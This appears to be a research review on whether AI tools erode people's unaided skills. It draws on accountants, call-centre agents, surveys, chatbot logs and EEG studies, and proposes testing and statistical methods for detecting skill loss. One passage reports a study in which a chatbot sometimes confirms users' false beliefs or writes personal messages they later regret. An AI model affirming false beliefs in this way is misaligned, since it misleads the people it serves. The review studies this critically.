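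The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Offering explanations therefore does little for people's skill if they can finish the work without reading them.

This account is plausible, but it rests on one firm and the memories of four people who had experienced the loss. Nobody measured their skills before or during the years of automation. The tax rules had changed, so even an accountant who remembered the old method perfectly would have had something to learn. The accountants also had to get used to a new system while doing much more work by hand, which would have caused errors and frustration even without any loss of skill.

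At least one accountant had never managed fixed assets without the program, so "deskilling" does not describe her case. Her colleague had previously done the work by hand but lost the ability.

The researchers built their model of the cycle from this case, so they cannot also use the case to test it. Other accountants they consulted found the model useful, which shows that people in the profession recognise what it describes, but not that it is correct. Researchers could test it by having randomly chosen accountants calculate a few assets by hand every month, then comparing their unaided work with their colleagues' after a year.

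The accountants began to regain their skills by studying the tax rules, working out the old program's methods from its past reports and attending compulsory training. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, they were clearly improving. Their recovery took considerable effort and outside help, so it is no reason to expect lost skills to return on their own.

### Call-centre agents during outages

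The call-centre results suggest the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. The company gradually gave 1,636 of them an assistant, based on an OpenAI language model, that suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average when they had the assistant.

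The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. In one case, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. These outages were an unplanned test of how workers performed without the assistant.

When the assistant was down, agents' chats were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before it was introduced, which suggests that the agents had learned from it rather than merely relied on it. This improvement grew with use, from very little after one month with the assistant to a clear gain after three.

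The improvement during outages is suspiciously large, however. Chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter with the assistant working, and agents are unlikely to have been faster without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that customers may have brought different kinds of problems during outages. Some agents also kept receiving suggestions, because an outage did not always affect everyone. The estimates are imprecise and cover only chat length. The researchers could not tell whether agents solved as many problems during outages, so some of the extra speed could have come from less thorough work.

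The gradual improvement is harder to attribute to easier problems during outages, since there is no obvious reason why agents who had used the assistant for more months would have met them. It is reasonable evidence that some agents learned from the assistant, but it doesn't show whether that learning lasts without it, because the agents had been using the assistant until shortly before each outage.

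### Why this assistant may have taught people

The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers, so its suggestions showed newer agents how skilled colleagues worked. An agent might learn to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. The agent then saw how the customer responded. Before the assistant, agents got feedback from a manager once a week, on a small selection of their chats.

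Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned by trying the suggestions. But as in the chatbot experiments, people chose how to use the tool, so the finding is only a correlation.

This finding seems to contradict the experiments in which people who copied a chatbot's answers did worst afterwards. The difference may be that call-centre workers can learn from the replies they copy because they can reuse them. A good question to ask a customer who cannot log in will work again the next day, whereas the solution to one fraction problem is useless for the next.

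Agents also still did much of the work themselves. They followed only 38 percent of suggestions on average, and even on normal days the assistant offered none in 30 to 40 percent of chats. They were responsible for every message, so they had to judge each suggestion. Some suggestions were wrong, which may have kept the agents alert but makes the study weaker evidence about correct help.

It is unknown whether the best agents lost any skill, because the outage results do not show separately how they performed without the assistant. With the assistant on, they solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and received slightly lower ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of thinking of better replies, which would mean they were making less effort.

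### The practice that continued alongside the tool

| Group | What held up | What was weak without the tool | Practice while using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Basic control of the aircraft | Precision, navigation and fault diagnosis | Some hand-flying, no navigation by beacon |
| Accountants | General accounting | Fixed-asset calculations and knowing which steps they required | Entering data, with little checking |
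| Call-centre agents | Speed gained with the assistant | Not measured beyond speed | Writing or approving every reply |

In all three jobs, people did best at the work they had continued to do themselves. Continued practice is the simplest explanation, and it agrees with Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that recent flying matters more than total experience, but it cannot be the only one. Mengelkoch and colleagues' pilots had no practice for four months and still lost far less of their control of the aircraft than of their memory for procedures. A model in which skill is a single quantity that decays with disuse would not account for this difference.

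The Polish endoscopists are a possible exception, because their detection rate fell even though they regularly worked without AI. If that fall was real, doing some work unaided does not always prevent skill loss.

The groups also differed in experience. Most of the call-centre agents who gained a lot were new or less skilled, so they had few skills to lose. The pilots and most of the accountants had learned their jobs before the automation took over. An assistant like the one in the call centre could teach beginners and still weaken experts' skills over several years, but a study lasting a few months would probably detect only the beginners' gains.

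## Indirect evidence from surveys, conversation logs and brain recordings

Pilots, accountants and call-centre agents have all had to work without their tools at some point, which let researchers learn something about their unaided performance. Some of the most widely quoted evidence about AI and skill is less direct and does not measure how a person's unaided skill changes over time. Surveys record what people fear or how they think they study, conversation logs record what they ask a chatbot to do, and brain recordings show activity during a task.

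Writers often cite surveys, conversation logs and brain recordings as if they measured skill loss. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups a student survey with a brain-recording study and interprets both as describing a decline in people's engagement and skills. Neither study compared anyone's unaided skill before and after using AI.

### What clinicians fear

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported that 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians in a US survey were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. ThePrint, an Indian news site, cited the same figures but said that growing reliance was already "eroding their ability to do their work themselves".

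The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The company, which sells medical reference software, had the polling firm Ipsos survey 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in March 2026. The question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", was not about whether clinicians' own skills had declined or whether they expected them to. Patients, who had no clinical skills to lose, answered the same question, and 68 percent were concerned.

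The survey report's definition of deskilling was also broad. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the report defines it as over-reliance that reduces both skills and the ability to spot AI's mistakes, which mixes skill loss with automation bias. If respondents understood the word this way, a nurse who worried only about missing the software's errors would have counted as worried about deskilling.

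Many of the clinicians had not used AI for long. In the company's 2025 survey, 43 percent of doctors said they had never used it at work, compared with 9 percent a year later. Their concern is therefore probably more a prediction than a report of experience. Asking them about their own skills would not settle whether they had lost any, because people can misjudge their abilities. Some airline pilots did, although the chess players knew they were relying on help too much.

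### Students who use AI more and report thinking less

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated how much they trusted AI and how routinely they used it for coursework. They also rated their own habits of reflecting on what they understood, wanting to know why an answer was right, and thinking critically about evidence.

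Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less of all three habits. The link was strongest for reflection. If one student's AI use was a standard deviation higher than another's, the statistical model predicted that their reflection score would be 0.66 standard deviations lower. The corresponding difference was 0.41 for critical thinking and 0.21 for the need to understand. (The confidence interval printed for the last figure contains only positive numbers, probably because its minus signs are missing.)

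Students answered all the questions in a single survey lasting about ten minutes, so the results can't show whether AI use or less reflective thinking came first. Using AI may have made students less reflective, but students who never liked to dwell on a problem may have turned to AI to finish sooner. A heavy workload could also cause both, by leaving students less time to think and more reason to take shortcuts.

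The statistical model does not show which of these explanations is correct. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed that trust affects use and that use affects engagement, because psychological theory suggested that order. But when one standardised variable predicts another, the strength of the link is the same in both directions. A similarly strong link would appear if unreflective students chose to use more AI.

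Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, but they raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which handing work to AI weakens students' abilities, leading them to hand over more. Huang and Vishnoi's mathematical model contains a similar loop. The survey did not test students' abilities, so it cannot confirm that they weaken, and a student who reports little reflection may still solve the problems alone. Following students over several terms could show whether heavy AI use comes before a fall in engagement. Randomly restricting AI in some classes would be a stronger test.

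### Chatbot users who hand over decisions

Conversation logs are more reliable than self-reports about how people use AI, because they record what people do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values.

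After an initial screening, an AI model rated conversations from "none" to "severe" in three categories. Reality distortion includes cases where the chatbot confirms a user's false belief, such as that the government is plotting against them. Value judgement distortion covers people who let the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Action distortion covers people who let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

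Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe kinds each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) and health (about 5 percent) than in conversations about software (under 1 percent).

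These rates depend on how accurately the model rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have rated mild cases as moderate or the reverse, which could change the rates by topic considerably.

The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot and mention it.

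Action distortion is the category closest to skill loss. In one group of conversations, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. According to the AI-generated summary, they did so "without developing independent communication capacity". A transcript cannot establish that, because it shows that someone asked for a script but not whether they could have written the message themselves or had ever been able to.

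Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have measured ability. They write that their concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities" and that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. The researchers analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not follow a user from month to month. Reality distortion usually involves bad answers from the chatbot, which is a different problem from harm caused by correct help.

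Logs are more informative when researchers can connect them to a test. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a study of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could easily answer, and the study found a lasting drop in performance on later questions in supervised tests. These tests measured what students could do without AI, though other changes in education during those years may have contributed to the results.

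### Replies that may encourage dependence

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) examined the chatbot's side of the conversation in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. Their Cognitive Atrophy Bench uses 1,576 real counselling conversations about problems such as anxiety, depression and family conflict. Five AI models produced 42,230 replies to the clients' messages.

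Reviewers training in clinical psychology rated examples on 20 attributes of the client's message and the reply, including whether the reply gave instructions, asked open questions or made assumptions about the client. Badawi and colleagues combined the ratings of the replies into a risk score from 0 to 1. All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations, where the number of passages giving direct advice roughly doubled between the first and sixth turns.

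Badawi and colleagues state that the benchmark measures "atrophy-inducing response patterns and not user-level atrophy itself". The clients' messages came from existing counselling data, so no client reacted to the models' replies. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) add in *When AI helps too much* that they are not claiming a single conversation causes harm.

However, calling the replies "atrophy-inducing" assumes that they weaken people's abilities, which the benchmark does not test. The assumption is plausible, because a person who always gets a solution has less reason to look for one. But people can also learn from direct advice. A chatbot might tell an anxious person to write down a worry and list the evidence against it, and the person might later use this technique without the chatbot. The call-centre agents seem to have learned from suggested replies in a similar way.

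### Brain activity during essay writing

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp, to record brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions. Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

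The main measure was connectivity, or how strongly signals at different electrodes are statistically related. It was weakest in the ChatGPT group, stronger in the search-engine group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after writing. In the fourth session, people who had stopped using ChatGPT showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm of using AI "cognitive debt".

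Lower brain connectivity while someone uses ChatGPT is not evidence of lost skill. Reading and editing a chatbot's text is a different task from composing an essay, so we would expect different brain activity even if the person could write as well as before. Similarly, a healthy person's leg muscles work less in the Lokomat, a robotic device that helps move the legs, but that doesn't mean the person has become worse at walking.

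The fourth session comes closer to a withdrawal test, because former ChatGPT users had to write alone. But the researchers had never recorded those people writing unaided before they used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show a decline. The people who wrote without tools from the start had already practiced doing so for three sessions, so a difference between them and the former ChatGPT users could at most show the effect of missing that practice. *Prober.ai* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that cognitive debt accumulates.

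In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even for the more usual 80 percent, the same calculation gives about 100, nearly twice as many as took part. They also note that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for false positives.

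The connectivity results are also hard to interpret. According to Stanković and colleagues, a connection counted as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. The ChatGPT group had more significant connections in the beta band than the group without tools. Lower connectivity could also reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or less motivation.

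The quoting results are easier to understand but are weak evidence about writing skill. People may remember a sentence better if they composed it themselves, just as students who had programmed without AI were better at recalling their own code. The search-engine group was not significantly worse at quoting than the group without tools, which does not fit the idea that more outside help always creates more cognitive debt.

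Kosmyna's team is more cautious than many who cite the study. The project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, says the findings are preliminary and calls for larger samples and research on longer-term effects. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

### Where to test people without AI

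Indirect evidence can help researchers decide whom to test and on which tasks. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, many clinicians said they used AI to check drug interactions. A hospital could give clinicians who do this a set of prescriptions and see how many dangerous combinations they find without AI. Testing soon would be valuable because 9 percent of doctors and 18 percent of nurses said they never used AI at work, and their results could serve as a baseline if they start.

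In the student survey, students who enjoyed technology and felt confident using it tended to use AI more and, through that use, to report lower engagement. This suggests testing students who might not seem at risk, as well as those already struggling.

Based on the logs, writing personal messages seems to be a skill worth testing in chatbot users. Researchers could ask frequent users to write a difficult message alone and repeat the exercise several months later. Cognitive Atrophy Bench could help them design an experiment on which kind of assistance does harm. They could randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives direct advice or one that asks open questions, then see how well each group handles a new problem without AI.

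Brain recordings could help explain a loss of skill once a test has found one. If the people with the lowest brain connectivity while using ChatGPT later showed the largest declines in unaided writing, EEG might give an early warning. If the two were unrelated, low connectivity during assisted work would be no reason for concern.

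## How to detect and measure a loss of unaided skill

Deskilling shows up only in comparison with an earlier score, so measurement has to start before the tool arrives. Old records can sometimes replace a missing baseline, as they did at the Polish clinics, but they often measure something different. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a failed attempt to use public data from 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so the gap couldn't show how AI had affected their ability.

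### A testing procedure

Before the baseline test, researchers need to break the skill into parts, because a tool usually takes over only some of them. During a colonoscopy, the doctor steers the camera, exposes the folds of the colon, notices growths and judges what they are. Detection software mainly helps with noticing. If doctors only had to classify photographs of polyps, the test would miss a decline in noticing, because each photograph already shows them where to look. Some of the Finnish accountants didn't know that a step existed. To detect this, a test would have to give them a whole set of accounts to complete, because questions about each step would remind them of it.

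Once people have the tool, they repeat the unaided test at intervals, perhaps every three months. Each round needs new questions of equal difficulty, because people do better on questions they have seen before.

Some tests should come after a delay. Researchers can randomly assign half of the group to be tested immediately and the other half weeks later, since taking an immediate test is practice that could raise people's later scores. In Barcaui's trial of 120 students, the delayed test was a surprise 45 days later, so nobody could revise for it. Students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

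The tests should also mix familiar kinds of problem with new ones, because someone who does well only on the familiar kind may be remembering answers.

Researchers can measure how quickly people relearn the skill. Suppose an accountant originally needed 20 practice problems to master a calculation. If 4 are now enough to bring back the old score, most of the skill was still there, but if the accountant needs 20 again, little of it was left.

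### Separating skill, persistence and disruption

Suppose a person's score falls from 80 to 60 when they lose access to the tool. If brief disruption caused the drop, most of the extra errors should come in the first few problems, and the score should return to about 80 later that day or the next without any practice.

If the person has become less persistent, they will skip more problems or spend less time on each. But skipping can also be a sign of lost skill. Someone who could solve 80 problems but gives up after 60 gets the same result as someone who can now solve only 60 and skips the rest. Both get 60 right and none wrong. Liu and colleagues recorded skipped and solved problems separately, which showed the reluctance to keep trying but could not fully settle whether people skipped problems because they had lost persistence or skill.

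A better test gives people a reason to try. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the group for each correct answer, or remove their skip button. If their scores return to 80, the problem was persistence. If people work hard, still fail several days later and improve only with practice, they have probably lost skill. A partial recovery may mean that the same person has more than one of these problems.

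### Three quantities

Three simple subtractions describe the results:

assisted gain = score with the tool − score without it, both measured now

change from baseline = unaided score now − unaided score before the tool

shortfall = unaided score of similar people who never had the tool − unaided score of the tool's users, both measured now

These can lead to different conclusions, as in the invented scores below. In each row, the people who never had the tool started at the same level as those who did.

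| Group | Unaided before | Unaided now | With tool now | Never had tool, now | Assisted gain | Change from baseline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 40 | 55 | 90 | 70 | 35 | +15 | 15 |
| Experts | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| Experts with harder cases | 80 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 20 | −10 | 0 |

The trainees have improved, but they score 15 points lower than people who learned without the tool. Both groups of experts score 10 points lower than before. But in the last row, the scores of colleagues without the tool fell just as far because everyone's cases became harder, so there is no reason to attribute that group's decline to the tool.

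Trattner describes a study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people became less accurate over several weeks on new items that they attempted immediately after using AI. The study had no group that never used AI, so it could not show whether AI caused the decline.

The assisted gain is the least useful of the three for detecting harm. It is largest for the trainees, who lost no skill. It also grows whenever the tool improves. If a new version raised the experts' assisted score from 90 to 95, their gain would rise from 20 to 25 even if their unaided skill stayed the same.

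A large benefit during assisted work doesn't imply a large loss afterwards. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) illustrates this with the Turkish school experiment, in which students who used the hint-giving tutor did better than those who used the open chatbot, during practice and on the exam.

Di Santi and Florida divide the change from baseline by the time between tests to get a "drift rate". They treat a rate of zero or above as a sign that people are keeping their skill. The trainees in the table would meet this criterion despite their shortfall, so the drift rate can detect deskilling but not a failure to acquire skill.

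### How many colonoscopies a reliable test needs

The fall reported in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, shows how much data a test may need. For two equal periods, the usual formula for the number of colonoscopies in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224, n is about 820. The Polish study had fewer than that in both periods. It would have had about a 75 percent chance of detecting such a fall if every result were independent.

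Few individual doctors could do that many colonoscopies. *Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection* (Catlow, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) reports the workloads of 530 endoscopists in England over a year. A third did 55 colonoscopies or fewer, a third did 56 to 147, and the busiest did 778. The year included part of the COVID-19 pandemic, so normal workloads may be higher. But even with the software off for every patient, the busiest doctor would have needed more than a year to complete one period.

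With 100 colonoscopies in each period, a test would detect a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent only about one time in six. The rate would have to fall to about 13 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Finding no significant fall in one doctor's rate is therefore weak evidence that the doctor has kept their skill.

Counting every adenoma, instead of only recording whether a patient has one, might make a loss of skill easier to detect. MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, calculated the chance of detecting a 50 percent difference, from 0.30 to 0.45 adenomas found per colonoscopy, with 200 procedures in each period. The chance was 69 percent using the full count and 61 percent using the detection rate, the share of patients with at least one adenoma found.

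But this calculation assumes that adenomas are spread randomly among patients, when some patients have several and most have none. In the first Polish period, doctors found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy. If those had been spread randomly, doctors would have found at least one in about 42 percent of patients, but they did so in only 28.4 percent. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy was also the less sensitive measure in that study, because only the fall in the detection rate was statistically significant.

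MacKenzie and colleagues also tested a method called shrinkage, which moves the detection rates of doctors with few procedures towards the group average. In their simulation of one year's work, shrinkage and adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination together raised the correlation between detection rates and true ability from 0.73 to 0.88. This helps in comparing doctors, but shrinkage could hide a real decline in a doctor who does few colonoscopies.

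### Results from the same doctor

The figure of 820 assumes that every colonoscopy is independent. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results because they share that doctor's experience, habits and equipment, as Cook, Bruckner and colleagues (2012), in *Clustering in surgical trials*, explain for surgery. To compare doctors who use AI with doctors who never have, researchers multiply the sample size by:

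1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per doctor, and ρ measures how much more alike one doctor's patients are than patients of different doctors. *Improvement of participation rate in colorectal cancer (CRC) screening*, a plan for a trial with family doctors, gives a typical range of 0.001 to 0.05 for ρ. With 20 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group would then need about 1,600 colonoscopies from 80 doctors.

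Comparing the same doctors before and after AI removes the effect of stable differences between them. If all of them declined by the same amount, 820 colonoscopies per period would still be about the right sample size. But doctors may change by different amounts. Kaminski, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Leadership training to improve adenoma detection rate in screening colonoscopy*, allowed for this with a statistical model that gives each doctor a separate starting level and a separate change in each phase.

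Suppose the true changes vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A study with 19 doctors, as in Poland, and 820 colonoscopies per period would detect an average fall of 6 points about 57 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 3,100 colonoscopies per period with 19 doctors, but only about 1,260 with 40. Testing more doctors is therefore much more efficient than testing each one for longer.

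Studies of chatbot users also need large samples. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in everyday use, at most about half the size of the effects found in some trials. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups, before allowing for clustering within courses.

### Cumulative sum charts

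A comparison of two periods produces a result only after the second period ends. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every case. It adds up small departures from the expected result and signals when the total crosses a limit.

A doctor might normally find adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. A chart to detect a fall in that rate could add 1 point after each colonoscopy without an adenoma and subtract 3 after each one with an adenoma, never going below zero. At the doctor's normal rate, these steps average −0.14 points, so the total usually stays low. If the rate falls to 22.4 percent, the steps average +0.10 points and the total tends to climb.

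With the limit at 25, this chart would take an average of about 140 colonoscopies to detect the fall, but it would give a false alarm about once every 560 colonoscopies if the doctor had not changed. Raising the limit to 40 would reduce false alarms to about one in 2,800 colonoscopies, but detecting the fall would then take about 270. A clinic with 20 doctors who each did 100 unaided colonoscopies a year could expect three or four false alarms a year at the lower limit and fewer than one at the higher.

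The chart looks much faster than a test with 820 colonoscopies per period, but it allows more false alarms and treats the doctor's normal rate as known. An estimate of that rate from 200 earlier colonoscopies could easily be 6 points too high, and the chart would then tend to signal a decline even if the doctor's skill had stayed the same.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tried such charts on records from a hospital in Bristol, England, tracking how many newborns had a low Apgar score, a quick measure of health after birth. Among women who had not given birth before, the chart signalled after 755 deliveries, when 7 babies had low scores, compared with the 4 or 5 expected at the usual rate. Their limit gave a false alarm of an increase about once every 1,730 deliveries. They stress that a signal does not prove that care has got worse,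 and that staff should first check the data.

Charts can also allow for differences between patients. Finding nothing in a 45-year-old should add less to a doctor's total than finding nothing in a 70-year-old, who is more likely to have an adenoma. This works only if the predictions of each patient's risk are good. Sibanda and Sibanda's were not, so they drew separate charts for women with and without previous births, which left fewer births on each chart and more charts that could give false alarms.

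### Early signs during assisted work

Unaided tests require a lot of resources, so it would help to find warning signs in ordinary assisted work, but such signs can be ambiguous. For example, when a patient walks with the help of a robot, low muscle activity may mean that the patient is slacking or has less need to brace, and high activity may mean that the patient is resisting the machine.

Gaze is just as hard to interpret, since reduced eye movement during colonoscopy could mean passive waiting or careful searching. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. Their gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, so gaze may give little warning of skill loss while an assistant is working correctly.

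People who ask for help more often may be losing skill, but they may also have harder work or a better tool. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by recording how long people try before asking for help on tasks of known difficulty. Sánchez suggests tracking how often clinicians override the AI, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either blind acceptance or an accurate system. If the assistant is always right, even the most skilled user would never need to override it, so the override rate would not measure skill.

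People may skip tasks because they have become less persistent or because skipping is a sensible use of time. In many jobs, people can't skip tasks openly, so reluctance might appear as delays or as more cases passed to colleagues. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between how well people thought they had done and how many discs they held. That is strong enough to justify testing someone who feels less capable, but self-assessment can't replace the test.

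### Audits without AI and the dependency index

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods when doctors practise without it, either with patients or in simulation. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) recommend similar sessions for trainees, along with formal assessments and extra teaching on growths that are hard to spot.

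Sánchez also supports regular unaided audits but calls them a research question, because nobody knows how often to do them or how small a decline they could reliably detect. The sample-size calculation gives a rough answer for colonoscopy. A clinic that does 5,000 procedures a year and turns the software off on one day in ten would take about 20 months to collect 820 unaided colonoscopies. That would be enough to monitor the department as a whole but would reveal little about most individual doctors. The clinic should choose the days in advance, ideally at random, so that doctors cannot keep the software on for their hardest cases.

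Auditing can change performance. Catlow and colleagues sent endoscopists monthly reports on their results for nine months. Polyp detection rates were about 10 percent higher than at clinics without the reports, although the main measure, which adjusted for differences between patients, did not improve significantly. The difference in detection rates was no longer significant after the reports stopped. Regular feedback could therefore temporarily hide a loss of skill. Scheduled practice without AI may also preserve the skill it measures. That is good for patients, but the results then don't show what would happen to doctors who never practised.

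Kaminski and colleagues' trial shows no consistent sign that doctors try harder when they know about an audit. They measured the work of doctors who led Polish screening centres while the doctors knew they were under close observation, and again when they did not. Detection fell by 1.7 points in the group that had received special training and rose by 1.2 points in the other.

An essay published by Social Europe proposes that public institutions track a "dependency index", the gap between what staff achieve with AI and without it. This gap is the assisted gain, so it would rise whenever the software improved. Di Santi and Florida's dependency ratio divides the AI's own score by the joint score, so it leaves out the person's unaided performance. An institution would learn more by recording assisted and unaided scores separately and comparing each with its own baseline.

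Who sees the scores also matters. For students, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends that researchers, rather than the teachers who give grades, control the data, and that nobody use the data for important decisions about individuals. Similar rules would make employees less likely to avoid difficult cases or practise just before a test. But a hospital could not reasonably ignore a doctor whose unaided work was unsafe, so it would have to tell staff in advance what result would lead to retraining.

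### The cost of switching off a helpful tool

If detection software works, a clinic that turns it off for an audit may miss some patients' adenomas. In the pooled trials described earlier, the software helped find adenomas in 8 more patients per 100, although many observational studies have found no benefit. Sánchez describes a trial with a larger gain of about 14 per 100, mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Neither that trial nor another that Sánchez reviews measured whether fewer patients developed cancer or died of it. An audit could therefore miss adenomas in anywhere from 0 to 14 more patients per 100.

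A clinic can compare the harm an audit would cause with the harm it is meant to detect. Suppose the software is on for 95 percent of 5,000 patients a year, and unaided detection has fallen by 6 percentage points. Among the 250 patients examined without the software, doctors would miss adenomas in about 15 patients whose adenomas they would once have found. If switching the software off leads doctors to miss adenomas in 8 more patients per 100, an audit of 500 patients would add 40 misses. The audit could still be worthwhile if the clinic used the result to prevent losses for many years, or if lost skill also made doctors worse at finding growths that the software misses. But the clinic should first study the unaided work that already happens during breakdowns or in rooms without the software.

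Software could also hide its boxes until the doctor has finished inspecting a section of the colon, then show them before the camera moves on. The clinic would learn what the doctor found alone, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. But this would take longer, and doctors might search less carefully if they knew the boxes were coming.

Simulation can replace live testing when it reproduces the part of the work that the tool took over. In a large Swedish mammography trial described by Sánchez, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, so switching it off to test radiologists could leave cancers undetected. Radiologists can instead show their unaided skill by reading stored mammograms from women whose diagnosis is already known. Colonoscopy videos are a less complete test because the viewer does not control the camera.

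Simulated cases also remove the problem of changing patients, because every doctor can diagnose the same cases. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* describes a trial in which family doctors diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients. Each doctor took part for about three hours. The researchers calculated that they needed 102 doctors per group to detect a rise in accuracy from 42 to 50 percent. A similar test could include rare, dangerous illnesses that a doctor might not see for years.

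Simulation is less suitable for measuring attention, because people know they are being tested and a set of mammograms with many cancers keeps them more alert than a normal day, when almost every image is clear. If the Polish endoscopists had become less watchful but not less able, they might have done well in a simulator. To detect that kind of loss, clinics need results from ordinary unaided work with patients.

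## How to attribute the loss, and who answers for it

Even a careful test of unaided skill shows only that people have got worse, not that the tool made them worse. Before blaming the tool, researchers have to rule out other changes that happened at about the same time.

### Other reasons for a decline

Performance may have fallen because the work became harder, as may have happened at the Polish clinics, or because the staff changed. Suppose ten doctors each find adenomas in 30 percent of their patients and five of them leave. If their replacements find adenomas in 20 percent, the team's average falls to 25 percent, although nobody has lost any skill. Following the same people avoids this problem, but over ten years their eyesight and reaction speed may decline with or without a tool.

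Fatigue can be mistaken for skill loss when people work unaided at different times from when they work with AI. If a clinic's AI-equipped rooms are free only in the morning, its doctors will work without AI mostly later in the day, when they are tired. People may also practise less for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a promotion to management.

A change in who handles which cases is especially easy to mistake for skill loss, because it can begin on the day the tool arrives. Suppose a radiologist reads 95 percent of easy X-rays correctly and 75 percent of hard ones. If half of the X-rays are easy, the radiologist's accuracy is 85 percent. The hospital then lets AI read most of the easy ones, so that nine in ten of the radiologist's cases are hard. The radiologist's accuracy drops to 77 percent with no change in skill. Testing the radiologist on equally difficult sets of stored X-rays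 before and after the change would show that the skill had stayed the same.

### Comparing users with non-users

Difference-in-differences is a method for removing changes that affected everyone. It compares the change among people who got the tool with the change among similar people who did not. Suppose doctors at clinics that introduced AI found adenomas in 28 percent of patients before and 22 percent afterwards, always working without it. Over the same months, the rate at clinics that never had AI fell from 28 to 25 percent:

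estimated effect = (22 − 28) − (25 − 28) = −3 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the tool for all 6 points. Half of that fall also happened where there was no tool.

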